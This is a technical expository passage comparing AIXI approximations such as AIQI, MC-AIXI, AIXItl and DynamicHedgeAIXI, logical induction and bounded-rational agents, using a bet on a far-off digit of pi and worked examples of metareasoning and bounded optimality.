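AIQI learns the return of an action only H cycles later, so it rotates through N predictors, each responsible for one cycle in every N. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, and the agent should come within 0.1 of the best value on a scale from 0 to 1, the settings in Kim and Lee's theorem are H = 66, N of at least 104, at least 1,000 distinct levels of return, and a random action in at most 0.1% of cycles.

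With suitable settings, AIQI eventually stays within the chosen margin of the best achievable value in every environment its theorem covers. If the margin is small, AIXI and all other agents that never act randomly lack this guarantee. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. It also compares AIQI with the best that is still possible in its current situation, so opportunities AIQI has already destroyed don't count against it. The theorem again assumes realizability, which here means that the predictors' hypotheses include the true distribution of AIQI's own returns.

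AIQI can't reliably learn from someone else's experience. If it watches a poor chess player, it learns how games end when that player continues them, so it may undervalue a strong move that the player usually fails to follow up. AIXI would learn the rules of the environment from the same games and work out a better continuation. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can stay well below the best achievable value in such cases, even where AIXI approaches that value.

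### Giving MC-AIXI better models

Other researchers kept the basic design of Veness and colleagues' MC-AIXI and widened its range of models. In 2022, Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng published an agent that reduces its history to features written in formal logic, automatically selects the useful ones, and applies a generalised form of CTW to them. A feature can refer to events far in the past. For instance, "the last reward came 99 cycles ago" would let the agent predict a reward that comes every hundredth cycle, which MC-AIXI could not do.

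In 2024, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter addressed the case in which the initial set of models is wrong. Their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, accepts new models from a human operator while running and adjusts the prior over the changing set with a variant of Hedge, an algorithm for combining expert advice. Both teams tested their agents on controlling simulated epidemics in contact networks and found that the approach worked.

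These designs differ in when they do their computing and in what they give up.

| Design | Computed in advance | Computed at each decision | What is lost compared with AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on random programs | Running the programs and training the network | One pass per predicted symbol, plus any planning | The error bound for each single environment |
| Self-AIXI | Nothing, as it learns while acting | The average reward of predicted futures, for each action | Optimal planning from the first cycle |
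| AIQI | Nothing, as it learns while acting | One prediction of the return, for each action | Reliable learning from other agents' behaviour |
| MC-AIXI with logical features | Defining and selecting features | Prediction and planning | Environments that the features don't capture |
| DynamicHedgeAIXI | Building the initial models | Prediction with all current models, and planning | Environments that no supplied model captures |

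### Does a trained network inherit AIXI's optimality?

AIXI is optimal on average under its prior, and a perfectly trained network's predictions could be optimal in a similar sense, with the training distribution as the prior. This kind of guarantee is weak even for AIXI. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), every computable policy, even doing nothing, is almost optimal under some universal prior, and an AIXI agent built on one universal prior can score close to zero under another. The prediction bound is a stronger guarantee because it holds in every computable environment, but Li and Teng show that it can fail for an approximate network.

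Researchers also disagree about whether language models approximate the universal mixture at all. Genewein and colleagues see compression as evidence that they do, since good predictions allow short encodings. Chinchilla, a language model trained only on text, compressed image data to 48% of its original size, compared with 62% for PNG. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that a model can achieve a low loss without weighting hypotheses by the length of their programs.

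The objection is correct, because the loss depends only on the predictions and not on how the model reaches them. The evidence also leaves out the size of the model. Counting Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters as part of the compressed file makes it about 140 times as large as the original gigabyte of data. The case is stronger for networks trained on random programs, since their training data is known to come from an approximation of the universal prior, but even they have only the average guarantee.

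Training teaches a network something about calculations it can't finish. Suppose some training sequences come from the earlier environment with the two large primes. A network that can't factor the product in one pass minimizes its loss by matching its probabilities to how often each digit occurs in such cases. Unlike AIXI, the network has in effect learned to hedge. But the designer still chose the number of layers, and nothing in the training requires the network to represent that limit.

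If a practical version of Self-AIXI often made mistakes in the second cycle because it had too little time to compute, it would observe those mistakes and p would fall, making it less willing to go right first. Its plans would therefore reflect its limited computation, but only through the actions it has seen itself take. A lower p could also come from a bad policy, and the agent has no separate estimate of what p would be if it had more time.

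## A bet on a calculation the agent cannot finish

A bookmaker offers an agent two options. The safe one pays 0.5. The other is a bet that a far-off digit of π is not 7, which pays 1 if the agent wins and nothing if it loses. The bookmaker has already calculated the digit on a much larger computer, but the agent has to choose before it could calculate the digit itself.

A sensible person would take the bet. As far as anyone knows, the ten digits appear about equally often in π, and nobody has found a quick way to predict a distant digit. Giving 7 a 10% chance makes the bet worth 0.9. This 10% is a case of logical uncertainty, because the digit is not random and anyone who knows the definition of π already has all the information that determines it.

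*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a computer that runs a known program. An observer may be unsure of the output because the input depends on an unseen coin toss, or because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and the observer hasn't worked that out. Thought alone can resolve only the uncertainty about the digit.

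The definitions of AIXI, AIXItl and MC-AIXI determine how each would choose, given a few assumptions. The agent has already played many rounds with digits near the decimal point, which it had time to calculate. Each observation gives the position of the next digit. The bookmaker announces every digit afterwards, whether or not the agent bet on it. The agent plans only one cycle ahead.

### AIXI knows the digit

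At first AIXI doesn't know what decides the bets. Suppose it has two main explanations. Program C treats each round as the toss of a biased coin that wins 90% of the time, and program P calculates the digit of π. (Strictly, C is a family of programs that contain the results of the tosses as extra bits.) If P is 300 bits longer than C, AIXI begins by strongly favouring C. But P predicts every round correctly, while C loses about 0.47 bits of weight per round on average. After about 640 rounds the two have equal weight, and after 700 rounds P's weight is about 300 million times C's.

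For the far-off digit, AIXI's formula uses whatever P prints in this round, however many steps P needs, so AIXI values the bet at almost exactly 1 or almost exactly 0. It bets if the digit is not 7 and takes the 0.5 if it is 7. Over many such digits it earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 per round, which is more than the sensible person's 0.9.

In the early rounds, AIXI also valued the bet at about 0.9, but only because it didn't yet know whether C or P was the true program; it always knew what P would print.

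Hutter deliberately left computing time out of the theory, as two of his examples show. One is the RSA message described earlier, which AIXI quickly learns to decrypt because only the rule's length matters, not its running time.

Hutter's other example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of towns. If the agent knows the distances, its formula already compares all the routes, so it names the best one in its first cycle. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10^16 routes. Hutter calls the performance of this "solution" unacceptable and says it merely replaces a hard problem with an uncomputable one. He contrasts it with finding paintings that a certain person likes, which the agent can only learn by showing them paintings and seeing the reaction. AIXI is a theory of problems like the paintings, but the bet on π is like the travelling salesman problem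 because there is nothing left to observe.

### AIXItl takes the safe option

AIXItl follows the candidate program with the highest estimate of its own future reward, and admits only candidates that provably never overestimate it. For the safe option, a candidate's estimate can be about 0.5, because that option yields 0.5 under P whatever the digit is. For the bet, the true value under P is either 1 or 0. A candidate that cannot calculate the digit must allow for the value being 0, so its estimate can be only slightly above 0. (The small excess comes from fast programs that also fit the past rounds but have little weight.) AIXItl therefore chooses the safe option.

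The agent would do the same if the safe option gave a reward of only 0.01. Over 100 rounds, it would collect a total reward of 1, while the sensible person would collect about 90.

This derivation assumes that t steps are too few to calculate the digit and that no proof of at most l_P bits establishes its value. Hutter mentions π, however, as an example where a short, slow program has a longer but faster equivalent. If this digit had such a faster program, a candidate could use it and claim the full value of a winning bet.

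AIXItl's claims also cannot be read as cautious probabilities, because they do not add up as probabilities must. Suppose the bookmaker sells one ticket that pays 1 if the digit is 7 and another that pays 1 if it is not. Each ticket alone has a provable value of about 0, but the two together are provably worth 1.

The result changes if all the earlier rounds were also about far-off digits. No candidate could then check that P fits the history, so none could count P's weight towards either option. Only fast programs such as C would be left. Under these, the bet is worth 0.9 and the safe option 0.5, so AIXItl would bet, and it would earn more in this case because it had been unable to learn the rule.

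### MC-AIXI learns the frequency and nothing else

MC-AIXI uses suffix trees to count past outcomes, and none of its models calculates π. If the agent has won 90 of the first 100 rounds, the KT estimator gives it a (90 + ½) / (100 + 1) chance of winning the next, or about 0.896, so it takes the bet, as a sensible person would.

But it would reach the same estimate for a digit that takes a microsecond to calculate. It never attempts the calculation, so its 90% doesn't reflect how hard the digit is to calculate.

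MC-AIXI also can't reason from one claim about a digit to another. Suppose the bookmaker introduces two new bets, one that the digit is 7 and one that it is odd. After four rounds of the first bet, with one win, and three rounds of the second, with none, the trees that track the two bets separately give 7 a probability of 1.5/5 = 0.3 and odd a probability of 0.5/4 = 0.125. These estimates contradict each other, because 7 is odd and so can't be more probable than an odd digit. More rounds would move them towards 0.1 and 0.5, but only through counting. If the bookmaker revealed that the next digit was even, a person would know that it was not 7, but MC-AIXI would first have to see many rounds in which such a hint came before the result.

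| | Value of the bet | Choice | Average reward over many far-off digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 1 or 0, depending on the digit | Bets unless the digit is 7 | 0.95 |
| AIXItl | About 0 | Takes the safe option | 0.5 |
| MC-AIXI | About 0.9 | Bets | 0.9 |
| Sensible person | 0.9 | Bets | 0.9 |

### Why the laws of probability forbid the sensible answer

Repairing AIXI by giving each possible digit a probability such as 10% would break the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, "A implies B" is true whenever B is true, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. Probability theory requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. A reasoner who obeys this law must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, then by the same argument the reasoner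 must be certain that it is not.

Probabilities that obey these laws are called coherent, and coherence requires certainty about every theorem, even ones nobody has proved. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

The usual defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument, developed by Bruno de Finetti and Frank Ramsey. Someone with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets that together are sure to lose money. But as Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, the bookmaker can exploit this person just by knowing a logical fact that the person doesn't. If our digit is 7, the bookmaker can sell a ticket on "not 7" for 0.9, knowing that it cannot win. The buyer is irrational by de Finetti's standard, although 0.9 was a reasonable price for anyone who couldn't do the calculation.

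I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1967, Ian Hacking suggested that people need to respect an implication only once they have proved it. This allows a 10% probability that the digit is 7, but it also allows 1% or 80%, since the person in our example has proved nothing about the digit. Leonard Savage, also in 1967, wanted probabilities to match how often similar claims are true, which gives 10%. His requirement is hard to state exactly because someone has to decide which claims count as similar.

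Haim Gaifman had started from the ideal in 1964, describing the coherent beliefs that a reasoner should approach with unlimited time. He also required that the reasoner's confidence in a general law approach certainty as it sees more and more of the law's instances, eventually including every one. In 2013, Hutter and co-authors defined a probability distribution over logical sentences that meets this requirement. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in the same year that no computable process can even approximate it, so this ideal, unlike some versions of AIXI, isn't limit computable.

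### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues give up Gaifman's demand about general laws in exchange for a computable method. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 90 cents for "this digit is not 7" means a probability of 90%. The reasoner publishes new prices every day and must buy and sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves theorems one after another. For instance, by day n it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

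The traders in this market are programs whose running time on day n is bounded by a polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains have no limit. A gain or loss counts as possible on a given day if some assignment of true and false consistent with the theorems proved so far would produce it. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader exploits the market.

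This is a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. A bookmaker who happens to know one digit can still win a dollar from a logical inductor, but no efficient strategy can keep winning forever.

Suppose the market always priced "not 7" at 50 cents. A trader could buy a share for one far-off digit, wait until deduction settled it, and then buy the next. Nine shares in ten would pay $1, so the average profit would be 40 cents a share. The trader might lose a few dollars to bad luck early on, but its gains would then grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep such prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, explains in the same way why logical inductors reason well in general: traders can profit from any pattern that an efficient method can find until the prices reflect it.

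The same pressure constrains the prices of "is 7" and "is odd" relative to each other. At MC-AIXI's prices of 0.3 and 0.125, a trader could sell a share in "is 7", buy one in "is odd" and keep 17.5 cents. If the digit is 7, the two payments cancel. If it is another odd number, the trader receives a further dollar, and if it is even, neither share pays. The trader profits in every case, so a logical inductor must eventually stop offering such prices, and it need not learn this from the outcomes of bets.

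Garrabrant and colleagues prove many properties of this kind. Three of them bear on the bet:

- If a sequence of claims looks random, with a fixed share of true ones, to every strategy that can use the market's prices, then the probability for the nth claim on day n approaches that share. So if the digits of π at rapidly growing positions really are hard to predict, the probability of a 7 approaches 10%.
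- If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems, their probabilities approach 1 by the day each appears, even if their proofs take far longer. For example, a slow program might always print 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. The inductor learns to expect one of these for each new input, long before anyone could finish running the program on it.
- In the limit, the probabilities become coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. The probability for any particular digit therefore ends at 0 or 1.

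The first result depends on an unproven assumption about π. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, note that it is unknown whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in far fewer than n steps.

### How slow it is, and what it says about one bet

The algorithm used to prove that logical inductors exist resembles AIXI's mixture. On day n it takes the first n traders on a list of all efficient ones, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. It searches for prices at which this large trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the rules only let a trader's orders change gradually as prices change. If a trader buys at a low price and sells at a high one, there is a price in between at which it does neither.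 The large trader's total gains stay below one dollar. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader would too, so none of them can.

A direct search is far too slow to use. It goes through possible lists of prices one by one and checks each against every assignment of true and false to the traded sentences. With only 100 sentences, there are about 10^30 assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "ultimately impractical".

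A more basic limitation would remain even with a faster search. *Logical Induction* proves that no computable function can take any theorem and give a day after which a logical inductor's price for it stays above, say, 99 cents. Such a function would provide a general method for deciding which sentences are provable, and no such method exists. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also objects that the theory gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task.

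The criterion also doesn't constrain any single bet. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on any finite number of days. It could price "not 7" at 20 cents today and turn down our bet without violating the criterion. So the theory explains why 0.9 is the right price to learn, but not why an agent facing its first far-off digit should already offer it.

### From prices to choices

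A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't act. Oesterheld and colleagues define rational choice directly, for an agent that faces a long sequence of decisions. They reject having the agent use the inductor's market prices to calculate expected rewards and pick the best option, because this requires probabilities for what would happen if the agent did something it is not going to do, and the market never settles bets on those.

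Their paper opens with almost the same bet as ours. One option pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and choose accordingly, which doesn't help an agent that can't calculate it.

In their theory, the agent makes a choice in each round and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

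1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues apply these conditions to binary digits of π with a safe option that varies from round to round, and the same reasoning covers our bet. A hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises 0.5 always delivers that reward, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.5. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.89. It earns 0.9 on average, so after 1,000 tests its total reward would exceed the total it promised by about 10. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either, so its estimate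 must rise to at least 0.89. By the first condition, the agent must then earn that much, which it can only do by taking the bet almost every time. A hypothesis that promises 1 would fall about 100 short of its promised total after 1,000 tests, so the agent may ignore it.

The argument assumes that the tests don't happen to favour rounds with a 7 or rounds without one. This holds if an agent with this much computing power cannot predict the digits.

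Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by having its hypotheses compete in an auction every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The winner pays its bid, chooses the action and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much go broke, but every hypothesis receives a small allowance, so they can eventually bid again.

The agent needs only slightly more time per round than its hypotheses. If they may take g(t) steps in round t, the agent takes g(t) times a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes, though a further theorem shows that g(t) steps alone are not enough. The agent avoids AIXItl's factor of 2^l in the computation for each round, but it needs more rounds instead.

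In the paper's example of an allowance, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n · i²) in round n. The thousandth hypothesis would wait about 10^217,000 rounds to save the 0.5 it needs to match a bid for the safe option. An allowance of 1/(√n · i²) also meets the paper's requirements and shortens the wait to about 60 billion rounds. However, it raises the limit on how much the agent can overestimate its rewards in total over the first million rounds, from about 24 to about 3,300.

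The theory also handles a problem that unlimited computation makes worse. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option here, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice and then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. The boundedly rational agent learns that it gets nothing whenever it takes the second option, and settles on the first. AIXI avoids the contradiction only because it is not computable, so its environments, which are all computable, cannot contain its program.

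Unlike logical inductors, these agents are not guaranteed to be coherent. An agent might learn to bet well on whether a number is 7 and on whether it is odd without ever connecting the two. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether stronger conditions would guarantee coherence. They also say that no theory could give the right odds for a limited agent to assign to a single mathematical conjecture, and that one has to settle for learning over many decisions.

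### Would a better approximation of AIXI learn this by itself?

Some of the earlier approximations hedge without any theory of logical uncertainty. MC-AIXI takes the bet. Hutter's time-limited mixture, which AIXItl replaced, excludes P because it is too slow. After enough rounds with far-off digits, the best remaining model gives "not 7" a probability of 90%. A neural network trained on such rounds would hedge the same way, as in the earlier case of the two large primes. In each case the limit on computation rules out the true explanation, and the agent treats what it can't calculate as if it were random.

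*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues, on theoretical rather than experimental grounds, that something similar should happen when a trained predictor answers questions about its own probabilities. For instance, the predictor's program and data already determine whether it gives some event a probability between 0.2 and 0.3. But because its computing power is limited, its answer to that question would in practice still be a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

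Other researchers think limited reasoning needs its own theory. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) calls the resource-bounded versions of AIXI and of Solomonoff's prior "somewhat ad-hoc" and argues for a decision theory that accounts for the resources that reasoning uses.

A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, a post about agents smaller than the world they live in, goes further, arguing that ideal theories of this type search over all practical strategies and follow the best, but the search itself is not a practical strategy. Any averaging or preference for simplicity that a real agent can carry out is already part of some program on AIXI's list, so AIXI only describes the extra advantage of doing these things without limits. A strong chess player makes nearly the same moves as someone who consults every possible player and follows the most successful one, but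 does not even approximately follow that procedure.

The commenter adds that there are many ways to approach the same ideal, and the ideal doesn't show which of them work well when cut short. For example, the Leibniz series, 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − …, and John Machin's formula both converge to π, but ten terms of the Leibniz series give 3.04, while ten terms of each series in Machin's formula give π to 14 decimal places.

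Replies in the same discussion defend approximation. One cites chess, where a shortened version of the ideal search, like Shannon's, works well. An ideal also helps when a practical method fails, because the first place to look for the fault is the simplifying assumptions that separate the two.

The commenter is right that AIXI can't show a limited agent how to hedge the bet, because AIXI knows the digit. But the objection also applies to the separate theories, as the commenter recognises for logical induction. A logical inductor's algorithm runs longer than any trader it has to withstand, and a boundedly rational inductive agent needs more time than its hypotheses do.

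On the evidence so far, approximations of AIXI can learn how often a type of claim is true if they see enough settled cases, but nothing in their definitions makes them respect the logical relations between claims they can't yet settle. A network trained on enough mathematics may well learn that a 7 is odd, but its guarantee covers only its average error over the training data. Logical induction does guarantee that these relations are respected, but it doesn't offer a usable algorithm. Researchers are also still finding negative results, such as those in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) on the limits of computable inductive logics.

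A logical inductor can represent its own limits to some extent. It assigns probabilities to its own future prices and to whether a program will stop within a given number of steps. But its algorithm fixes in advance what it calculates each day, and the designer of a boundedly rational inductive agent chooses how long the hypotheses may run. Neither agent can consider whether it is worth finishing the calculation of the digit.

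## Deciding how long to think

In the bet on π, a sensible person earns 0.9 per round on average without knowing the digit and would earn 0.95 by calculating it before each bet, so the calculation is worth 0.05 per round. If it costs more than that in electricity or lost time, the person should bet without it.

The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from calculating, minus the value lost by doing the calculation. Suppose a safe action is worth 0.5, a risky one is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, and a calculation would reveal what the risky action will yield. An agent that doesn't calculate takes the safe action and gets 0.5. An agent that calculates takes the risky action when it will yield 1 and the safe one otherwise, for an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Calculating is therefore worthwhile only if the agent loses less than 0.2 by doing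 it.

The calculation helps only when its result changes the agent's choice. If the risky action succeeded with probability 0.01, the calculation would be worth only 0.005, not counting the computation it uses, because it would almost always confirm the safe choice. It is worth the most, 0.25, when the probability is 0.5 and the agent has no reason to prefer either action.

AIXI never faces this choice. Once it has learned the rule that decides whether the risky action pays off, its formula already includes the result, so it gets 0.7 on average with nothing deducted for the calculation. Suppose we add a button that runs the calculation on an outside computer, displays the answer and deducts 0.1 from the reward. A limited agent would gain 0.1 on average by pressing it, but AIXI would not press it, because it could already predict the answer. Sunehag adds that an ideal that ignores computation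 also leaves out the benefit of doing a calculation once and reusing its result.

### Treating thought as a decision

In 1968, I. J. Good proposed that a chess program should choose what to calculate by how much each calculation is likely to improve its move. He later distinguished type I rationality, which means maximizing expected reward as AIXI does, from type II rationality, which means maximizing expected utility while "taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, 1995).

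Starting in 1988, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents it as a decision problem in which the agent's state consists of its current beliefs. The agent can perform a calculation, which changes those beliefs but carries a penalty, or stop and take the action that looks best. The value of a calculation includes the benefit of any later calculations it makes worthwhile, minus the total penalty.

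In principle, an agent could solve this problem by expectimax, alternating a maximum over calculations with an average over their possible results. But that takes time too. In the example of the risky action that succeeds with probability 0.4, calculating first adds 0.2 to the expected value, before subtracting the value of the time used. If deciding whether to calculate uses time worth 0.05, the calculation itself must use time worth less than 0.15 for the agent to gain overall. The agent would have to deliberate further to know whether the decision was worth that 0.05, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian note that deciding what to calculate is often harder than the original decision.

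The usual way around this problem is to estimate the value of a calculation with so little computation that the estimate's own use of time is negligible. Russell and Wefald evaluated each calculation as if it were the last one before acting. Their paper *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* describes an Othello program that uses this one-step estimate. The program soundly beat one using alpha–beta search, a standard method that skips moves that cannot affect the result, and it examined far fewer positions. Both programs used the same scoring rule.

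The same paper shows that the one-step assumption does not hold in general. Suppose a safe action is worth 0.7, and a risky one succeeds with an unknown frequency, with all frequencies from 0 to 1 initially equally likely. The agent can simulate the risky action, but each simulation reduces its payoff by 0.001. One success raises its estimate of the frequency from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 0.7. No single simulation can change the choice, so a one-step agent takes the safe action without simulating.

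Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 3/4. This happens with probability 1/3 and improves the decision by 0.05, so looking two steps ahead is worth about 0.017, while the expected penalty for calculating is only 0.0015. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove in *Selecting Computations* that the one-step agent never calculates when the optimal rule would stop, but it may stop too early. According to *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012), this problem gets worse in tree search.

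Hay and colleagues also prove limits on how much an optimal agent calculates. The average number of calculations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost per calculation. If the calculation worth 0.2 consisted of steps that each reduced utility by 0.01, an optimal agent would take at most 20 steps on average. In the example with the unknown frequency, if the safe action is worth λ and each simulation reduces utility by c, an optimal agent never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, which is 207 for the values in that example.

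An agent that decides optimally how long to think can still lose more utility by thinking than the decision is worth. Suppose a safe action is worth 1/2, and a risky one is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The risky action's chance of success is either 1/3 or 2/3, with even odds, and knowing which would be worth 1/12. The agent can learn about it by simulating the risky action, but a success and a failure cancel out as evidence, so whenever the two counts are level, the agent knows only what it knew at the start. If simulating was worthwhile then, it still is. If each simulation reduces utility by 0.001, then after 84 simulations the agent has lost more than the 1/12 it could have gained. If the counts are level at that point, it may rationally continue, because stopping doesn't recover the loss.

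### Why choosing simulations is not gambling

MC-AIXI's search uses an upper confidence bound to decide which action to simulate next. This rule comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler at a row of slot machines tries to earn as much as possible while finding out which machine is best, and loses real money on every pull of a bad one.

Hay and colleagues point out that simulating an action differs from playing a bandit, because simulating a bad action takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and only the action the agent finally takes affects its reward. A bandit rule therefore simulates actions with low estimated value less often than it should. It also doesn't specify when to stop, because its designers assumed that the gambler would keep playing.

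They derive an upper bound on the value of another simulation. The bound takes into account whether the result could still change the agent's choice. In the earlier example, the search had tried action A 90 times with an average of 0.6, and action B 10 times with an average of 0.5. The new bound is about 0.07 for B and 0.003 for A, so the agent should simulate B, whereas the upper confidence bound would choose A if its constant C were 0.1. If each action had 1,000 simulations and the same averages, both new bounds would be about 10^(−9), and the agent could reasonably stop.

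The value of a simulation also depends on the alternatives. Suppose action X is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with even odds, action Y is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with even odds, and action Z has a known value. The agent can learn the exact value of X or Y, but loses 0.2 for each one it learns.

| Value of Z | Expected result if the agent checks X first | Expected result if it checks Y first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
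| 1 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

If a rule scores each option using only what the agent knows about that option, a change in a third option cannot reverse the order of the other two. One such rule is optimal in bandit problems where the machines are independent and rewards are discounted by a constant factor at each step.

Hay and colleagues tested their method in Go on a 9 × 9 board, against the same program with its usual search. Their version used the new bound to choose among the moves available in the current position. It stopped when another simulation was worth less than a set threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. It won up to 64% of games, doing best with 10,000 simulations per move. Deeper in the search tree it still used the bandit rule, because the aim there is to estimate a position's value accurately, and they had found nothing better for this.

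The program therefore determined when to stop, but the experimenters set the threshold at 10^(−6) after trial games. Ideally, the threshold would equal what a simulation could contribute to a later move. Hay and colleagues doubt that a program can estimate this accurately.

### Paying for a whole program

In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) model a person as choosing a whole program, with utility that depends on both the program's answer and the resources it uses, such as running time or memory. In one example, the person has to say whether a number is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. Many people without a computer would pass on all but the simplest numbers.

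The value of a better program depends on which numbers are likely. About 1 in 27 numbers below 2^40 is prime, so if all of them are equally likely, a program that always prints "not prime" earns about $925 on average. A fast, perfect test would add only $75. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, blind guessing earns nothing on average and passing earns $1, so the perfect test adds $999 over passing.

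The model also assigns a value to information that only saves work. Suppose a safe holds a secret worth $1,000,000, its combination has 40 binary digits, and there is time to try 2^20 combinations. Trying them at random earns about $0.95 on average. Someone who knows the first 20 digits is certain to open the safe, so those digits are worth nearly the full million. A standard calculation of the value of information would value them at zero, because they contain no information about the secret itself.

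Halpern and Pass point out that it matters whether the person chooses the program before or after seeing the number. For any particular number, either the program that always prints "prime" or the one that always prints "not prime" is right, and it finishes immediately, so no real test can do as well. Russell and Subramanian raise a similar difficulty for type II rationality. If one judges each decision separately, the best deliberation is whatever short series of steps happens to end in the best move. One therefore has to judge a program by how it does over many possible inputs.

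The person also needs beliefs about how long each program will run and whether its answer will be correct. Halpern and Pass therefore allow "impossible" worlds, such as one in which a composite number is prime. Their model doesn't include a way to assign probabilities to these worlds, and they concede that calculating those probabilities takes computation too. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), they suggest that the model could also penalize thinking up options, as when a chess player looks for interesting lines of play. Each penalty makes the model more realistic but gives the person a harder problem to solve before choosing.

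### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by no longer asking for the best action or the best deliberation. Their standard, bounded optimality, asks for the best program that a given machine can run:

l_opt = arg max V(l, M, E), over every program l that runs on machine M

Here V is the program's expected utility over a set of environments E, and it includes the consequences of acting late. A program may reason about its own reasoning, but the time this takes counts like any other computing time.

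A chess program that searches every line of play to the end chooses perfect moves but loses on time. On a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, there are 2^(2^26) possible programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score under tournament rules. Bounded optimality is therefore always achievable, although nobody knows which chess program achieves it.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* works out the best program for a simple agent with three decision rules. The quick rule takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, the medium rule takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. With a known deadline of 6 seconds, the best program runs only the medium rule.

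Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and the agent must then use the best result it has. The slow rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, so a program that runs only this rule is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A program that runs the quick rule and then the medium one is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no combination of the three does better.

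Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads the postcodes on letters arriving at random intervals. It could use faster or slower neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

### Comparing the speed-up with AIXItl's

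Exact bounded optimality is hard to prove for complicated agents, so Russell and Subramanian also define an asymptotic version. A program meets this standard if there is a constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine k times as fast does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. They would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous".

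In their main example, k is 4. A universal program can handle any deadline by running the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. With the three rules above, it runs nothing, then the quick rule twice, then the slow rule. On a machine four times as fast, it has the quick rule's result after 0.5 seconds and the slow rule's after 2.75. Running the quick rule and then the medium rule on the original machine gives results after 2 and 7 seconds, so the universal program on the faster machine is never behind.

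Because the time limit doubles with each attempt, the total time is at most four times what the agent needs. All the earlier attempts together take less time than the last limit, which is itself at most twice what the agent needs.

AIXItl has a comparable guarantee. It matches every candidate program that is at most l bits long, uses t steps per cycle and has a short enough proof, but it needs up to t · 2^l steps per cycle itself. Its k is therefore about 2^l, or 10^30 for 100-bit programs. If l allowed every program that fits into 8 megabytes, k would have about 20 million digits.

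AIXItl's guarantee is also about the candidates' proved claims, whereas Russell and Subramanian compare the utility that programs actually achieve. The guarantee assumes that the environment waits until AIXItl answers. But AIXItl has the advantage of finding its own candidates, while the universal program needs someone to supply a good program for each deadline.

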